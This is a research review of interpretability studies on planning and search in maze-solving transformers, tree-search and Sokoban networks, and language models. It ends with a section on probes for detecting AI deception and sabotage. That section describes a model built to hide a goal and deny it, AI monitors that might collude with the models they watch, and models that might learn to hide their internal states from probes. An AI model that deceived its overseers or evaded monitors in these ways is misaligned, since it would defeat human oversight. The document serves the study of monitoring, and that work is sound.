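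Nobody appears to have replicated the maze experiments independently. Spies and colleagues promised to release their code and data "upon publication". Later maze research has cited the result without retesting it. For example, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes the study as showing that transformers construct causal world models.

The closest independent evidence comes from the taxi network and doesn't rely on an SAE. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's internal vectors at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction for every intersection. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they edited its position inside the network by replacing the direction for its real intersection with the direction for another intersection that was also one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would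 have been right from the new position. Random intersection directions worked in 8% of cases, and directions from linear probes worked in at most 59%.

The success rates are not comparable, because these edits changed where the taxi was on a fixed map, while the maze edits changed the map itself. The taxi results still support the team's doubts about probes, but they weaken the case for SAEs in particular, since simple averages worked very well. Terry would be a good model for comparing all three methods, because it seems to store each connection in a single direction.

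## What the results say about detecting search and planning

Editing Terry's internal map changes its routes, which shows that Terry uses the map but not how it turns the map into a route. It could compare possible routes before each step, or apply a rule to the map without looking ahead. Adding an opening to the map might change the route in either case. Spies and colleagues claim to have found a causal world model but make no such claim about search.

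### Does a correct first step require search?

Ivanitskiy argued in *Understanding Search in Transformers* that a reliable opening move means the network has already solved the maze. If so, researchers could look for the solution inside the network before it writes its first step.

On six-by-six depth-first mazes, Jirpy got 86.7% of first steps right, compared with 99.2% of steps at random points in the middle of a correct path. But most steps in the middle of a path involve no choice. If one step in ten came at a fork with two ways forward, a network that guessed at forks and followed corridors perfectly would still get 95% of its steps right. Jirpy did better than that, which suggests some skill at forks, but the comparison depends on how common forks are. A better measure would score decisions at forks separately, as tilmanr and colleagues had planned to do.

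Even a perfect score at forks wouldn't show that a network had looked all the way to the target. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines the *lookahead* a network needs as the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong one, whichever is shorter. In the team's example maze, the correct branch at (2,1) takes twenty steps to reach the target. The wrong branch runs through (3,1), (4,1) and (4,2) and then stops, so the lookahead is three. A network could rule out the wrong branch by checking those three cells, without working out the twenty steps to the target.

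Memorizing whole mazes can't explain jirpy's success. A six-by-six grid has about 33 trillion possible mazes without loops, and jirpy trained on five million mazes. It could still have memorized fragments, such as common dead-end shapes. Test mazes from a different generator would contain fewer familiar fragments.

Eliminating dead ends is a more serious alternative, though it can stall when the route meets a loop. Jirpy's first-step score was only slightly lower, at 84.4%, on mazes with percolation, which had about 2.5 extra connections on average. This is weak evidence against pure elimination, since many of the loops may have been far from the route. A stronger test would use only mazes where the route meets a loop with one short side and one long side.

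A network could also work backward from the target until it reached the origin. This is closer to search, because the network would compute the later steps before taking the first one. But in a maze the backward route has forks too, so the network would still need a way to handle several branches.

### What became of the 2023 hypotheses

Before they had results, tilmanr and colleagues listed mechanisms that they might find. They also thought it "fairly plausible" that the networks would learn no systematic search at all. The two maze papers tested only a few of these ideas:

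| Hypothesis | Result in the two papers | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some heads attend to neighboring cells | Preliminary support in hallway | Disable these heads and count illegal steps |
| The network represents the target explicitly | One candidate head in hallway | Disable the head and see whether paths miss the target |
| Early layers discard dead ends | Untested | Check whether branches disappear from the tip inward, then restore one |
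| The network explores several paths in parallel | Untested | Decode two candidate routes at a fork, then strengthen the weaker one |
| The network represents its future path | Not tested directly | Decode later steps, change them internally and see whether the path follows |
| Researchers can retarget the network's goal | Not attempted | Write in a new target and see whether the path leads there |

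The adjacency heads did more than the simplest version of the hypothesis predicted. tilmanr and colleagues expected some heads to attend to neighboring cells regardless of walls, and a circuit of at least two layers to take the walls into account. In a sample of 200, the head that Ivanitskiy and colleagues found in hallway attended overwhelmingly to neighboring cells with no wall in between. The first-layer heads in Stan and Terry, which gather each connection at a semicolon, could supply the information for such a circuit. But these heads and the hallway head are in different networks, and nobody has traced the whole circuit in any one of them.

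The evidence about targets is weaker. Another head in hallway consistently attended to the marker that closes the target's description. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that a later head uses this to find the target, which is one token before the marker. Hallway is poorly suited to studying how a network uses the target, because in mazes without forks the target matters only for choosing the initial direction and when to stop.

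To look for the future path, tilmanr and colleagues proposed training a probe for each cell to predict whether the path would pass through it. These probes would need a good baseline, since cells near the origin and target are more likely to be on the path in any maze. Spies and colleagues mention features involved in representing the path, but focused on isolating the connections.

Goal retargeting is most relevant to the project's original motive, but the 2024 edits moved walls and left the target unchanged. If a single kind of edit could send a network to any chosen cell in any maze, that would be good evidence that the network represents its goal separately and finds routes to whatever goal is represented. A network that relied on memorized habits would probably not respond to the edit so consistently.

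Ivanitskiy also proposed a way to detect an unintended goal. Each cell would carry a numerical label, and the researchers would train the network to go to the nearest cell whose label belonged to a secret set. They would then change the distribution of labels and see which cells the network headed for. If the network had learned a different goal that also fit the training mazes, the change might reveal it.

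Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had studied a different maze-solving network, objected to how the 2023 post discussed such goals. The post said that a system exploring future states might identify "alternative objectives" that seemed at least as rewarding. Turner asked whether "the system" meant the network or the training process, whether the network represented the objectives internally, and who "desired" the outcome. Can Rager agreed that the wording was "quite unclear". He explained that a transformer might learn an objective that achieves the same training loss as the intended one but doesn't generalize as the researchers want.

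Rager's reply clarifies the wording but doesn't answer Turner's question about internal representation. A network that always goes to the top right corner might represent that corner as its goal, or it might just tend to move up and right. Both would look the same during training, but retargeting could help tell them apart.

### Networks in which researchers found a planning mechanism

The closest comparison to the maze transformers comes from Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a chosen leaf. The input listed the tree's edges in shuffled order, much like the list of connections in a maze. The network trained on 150,000 trees and solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

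The network worked backward from the goal. The first layer copied each edge's parent node to the token for its child, and copied the goal to the token where the network would output its next step. Each later layer looked up the current node's parent, starting from the goal. If the path ran from A through B and C to the goal, one layer would find C, the next would find B, and the network could then move from A to B.

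To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the output of an attention head between two trees that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head's output encoded only that node, the swap should not affect performance. The network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five edges, as the account predicted. For longer paths, it processed other sections of the tree in parallel at otherwise unneeded tokens and joined them. It also had a fallback heuristic, which favored children that were not leaves.

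Stan and Terry's first layers similarly gather each connection in one place, but their later layers remain unexplained. The tree mechanism may not transfer directly to mazes, because a tree node has only one parent, so the network never had to choose between branches on the way up. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves upward, although they saw signs of similar mechanisms with other orders.

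Saparov and colleagues found a mechanism that handles branches. They trained small transformers to choose the next step toward a goal in a network of one-way links. Each token for a location stored a set of locations reachable from it, and each layer merged sets that overlapped. If B was reachable from A, and C from B, the next layer could record that C was reachable from A. In theory, the reach of these sets could double at every layer. In the transformer with the best training data, this account explained 92% to 99% of the examples in each test sample, compared with at most 5% in an untrained transformer.

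The training data made a large difference. Randomly generated problems usually needed a lookahead of only one or two, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further, while one trained on an even spread of lookaheads was nearly perfect. The maze team could sort its mazes by lookahead instead of path length. Larger problems remained hard to learn even for bigger networks, but the largest had only about 60 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about today's leading models.

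Sorting mazes this way could also help identify the mechanism. In a six-layer network like Terry, a mechanism that climbs one step per layer could reach about five steps, while one that doubles its reach with each layer could reach a few dozen. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a third possibility, a transformer that does depth-first search and can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead with *k* layers, or nine steps with six. A sharp drop in Terry's accuracy at one of these points would be a clue to which mechanism it uses. But small transformers may not learn to use their full depth. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), one trained from scratch solved most problems that needed three steps of planning but rapidly got worse beyond that. It often picked the right branch but failed to complete the path.

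The most detailed evidence of planning comes from a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The network learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck after a bad push. It runs the same layers repeatedly before each move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied it at FAR.AI, where Spies later worked, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans and selecting the one with the best predicted outcome. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and changing the internal plan could change the moves. But they found no mechanism for comparing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search.

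*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different standard, under which a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. The paper reports evidence of all three in a Sokoban network, which extended plans forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. In one example, the network began planning a route, abandoned it because it was blocked and planned a longer one. Nobody has yet decoded a plan from the maze transformers, so they haven't been shown to meet even the first condition.

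A second FAR.AI study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), worked out much of the mechanism. It found that parts of the network's memory each represented moving in a particular direction from each square. Obstacles produced negative values that spread back along a path and erased it, and when two paths competed, the stronger suppressed the weaker. Resetting the 59 parts that stored paths cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Resetting 37 randomly chosen path-storing parts still cut it by 41.3%.

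According to the 2025 study, the network is a mesa-optimizer. Its learned preferences differ slightly, though harmlessly, from its training reward, which penalized every step. The network doesn't represent a path's length and tends to choose whichever path connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one. The result is strong evidence that training can produce internal planning. Failing to find search is weak evidence that a network doesn't search, since researchers missed the competition between paths in the earlier study, so the maze transformers may have a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

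Researchers can also miss a representation by looking for it in the wrong form. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Probes could read the digit in a given cell with at most about 80% accuracy, but they could read perfectly which digits were already present in each row, column and box, which is what the rules of Sudoku depend on. Editing this information changed the network's preferred next move in 99% of 300 cases.

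A maze network might similarly organize its map by corridors and junctions as well as by individual connections. But the Sudoku result doesn't demonstrate internal search. The training solutions included guesses and backtracking as tokens, so the network could search in its written output, and the circuit that Kniazev and Fijalkow explained in most detail handles cells where only one digit is possible.

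Other navigation studies suggest that networks can navigate well without planning, or without a stable map. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) tested transformers in grids and branching mazes by blocking access to the places between the current position and the goal, and the results suggested that the networks didn't plan a path through those places. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) found that one network combined its past moves into a self-sufficient map by layer 8, while networks trained to find shortest paths appeared to keep recalculating their position from the moves.

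### Planning in language models

This problem is harder in language models because there is no list of correct routes to compare with. Researchers sometimes call it planning when they can decode a word that a model will write later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that a probe could also predict the future output of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan. To count something as planning, the paper requires evidence that representing a future word causes the model to write a context in which that word fits. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes representations that are only compatible with planning from those that affect what the model writes.

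By this standard, finding a maze network's future path with a probe would be only a start. Researchers would also have to change the network's representation of a later part of the path and show that the earlier steps changed to lead there.

### Why detecting planning matters for safety

*Guest Alex Spies Presents*, the unsigned announcement of a talk Spies gave in Tokyo, makes the safety case that planning is essential for any generally capable agent, so understanding it could help people monitor and control powerful language models. In the 2024 paper, Spies and colleagues argue more narrowly that if safety methods are going to monitor or change a model through its SAE features, researchers need to know how reliably they can find those features and how reliably the edits work.

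It is uncertain how much maze research can help detect search and planning. Ivanitskiy and colleagues say it remains unclear whether findings from toy models generalize to larger ones, though they see early results as grounds for optimism. Mazes are also unusually easy to work with because researchers know every connection and the correct route. They have no such reference for checking a language model's plans. Small networks with known answers could still be useful for testing whether a monitoring tool accurately reports what a network is doing.

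In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team argues for monitoring a model's internal states, because a monitor that reads only its outputs may miss a secret goal that the model consistently denies. To illustrate this, the team built a model that always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions and convincingly denied having that goal. The byline names only the team, so the article isn't evidence of Spies's personal views.

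The article argues that strategic deception probably requires a model to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. A probe might be able to read those representations. Probes also take little compute to run, and unlike a powerful AI monitor, a simple probe has no goals and so can't collude with the model it is monitoring.

Using probes this way requires less evidence than the maze edits did, because a lie detector can work without proof that the model uses the information it reads, as long as that information reliably accompanies lying. But a probe that relies on something incidental may fail when circumstances change. The article acknowledges this risk, calls generalization underexplored, and notes that decoding can lose information.

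*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a later FAR.AI paper, found that probes trained on a large and varied set of falsehoods detected sabotage by AI agents slightly better than monitors that read only the agents' actions. The probes also caught some lies that could not be detected from a transcript alone.

Models might also learn to hide information from probes. The deception team expects this to be harder in ordinary training than fooling a monitor that reads outputs, because suppressing internal representations tends to make a model less capable. It still recommends using both probes and output monitors, and warns against relying on lie detection alone when deploying an untrusted model.
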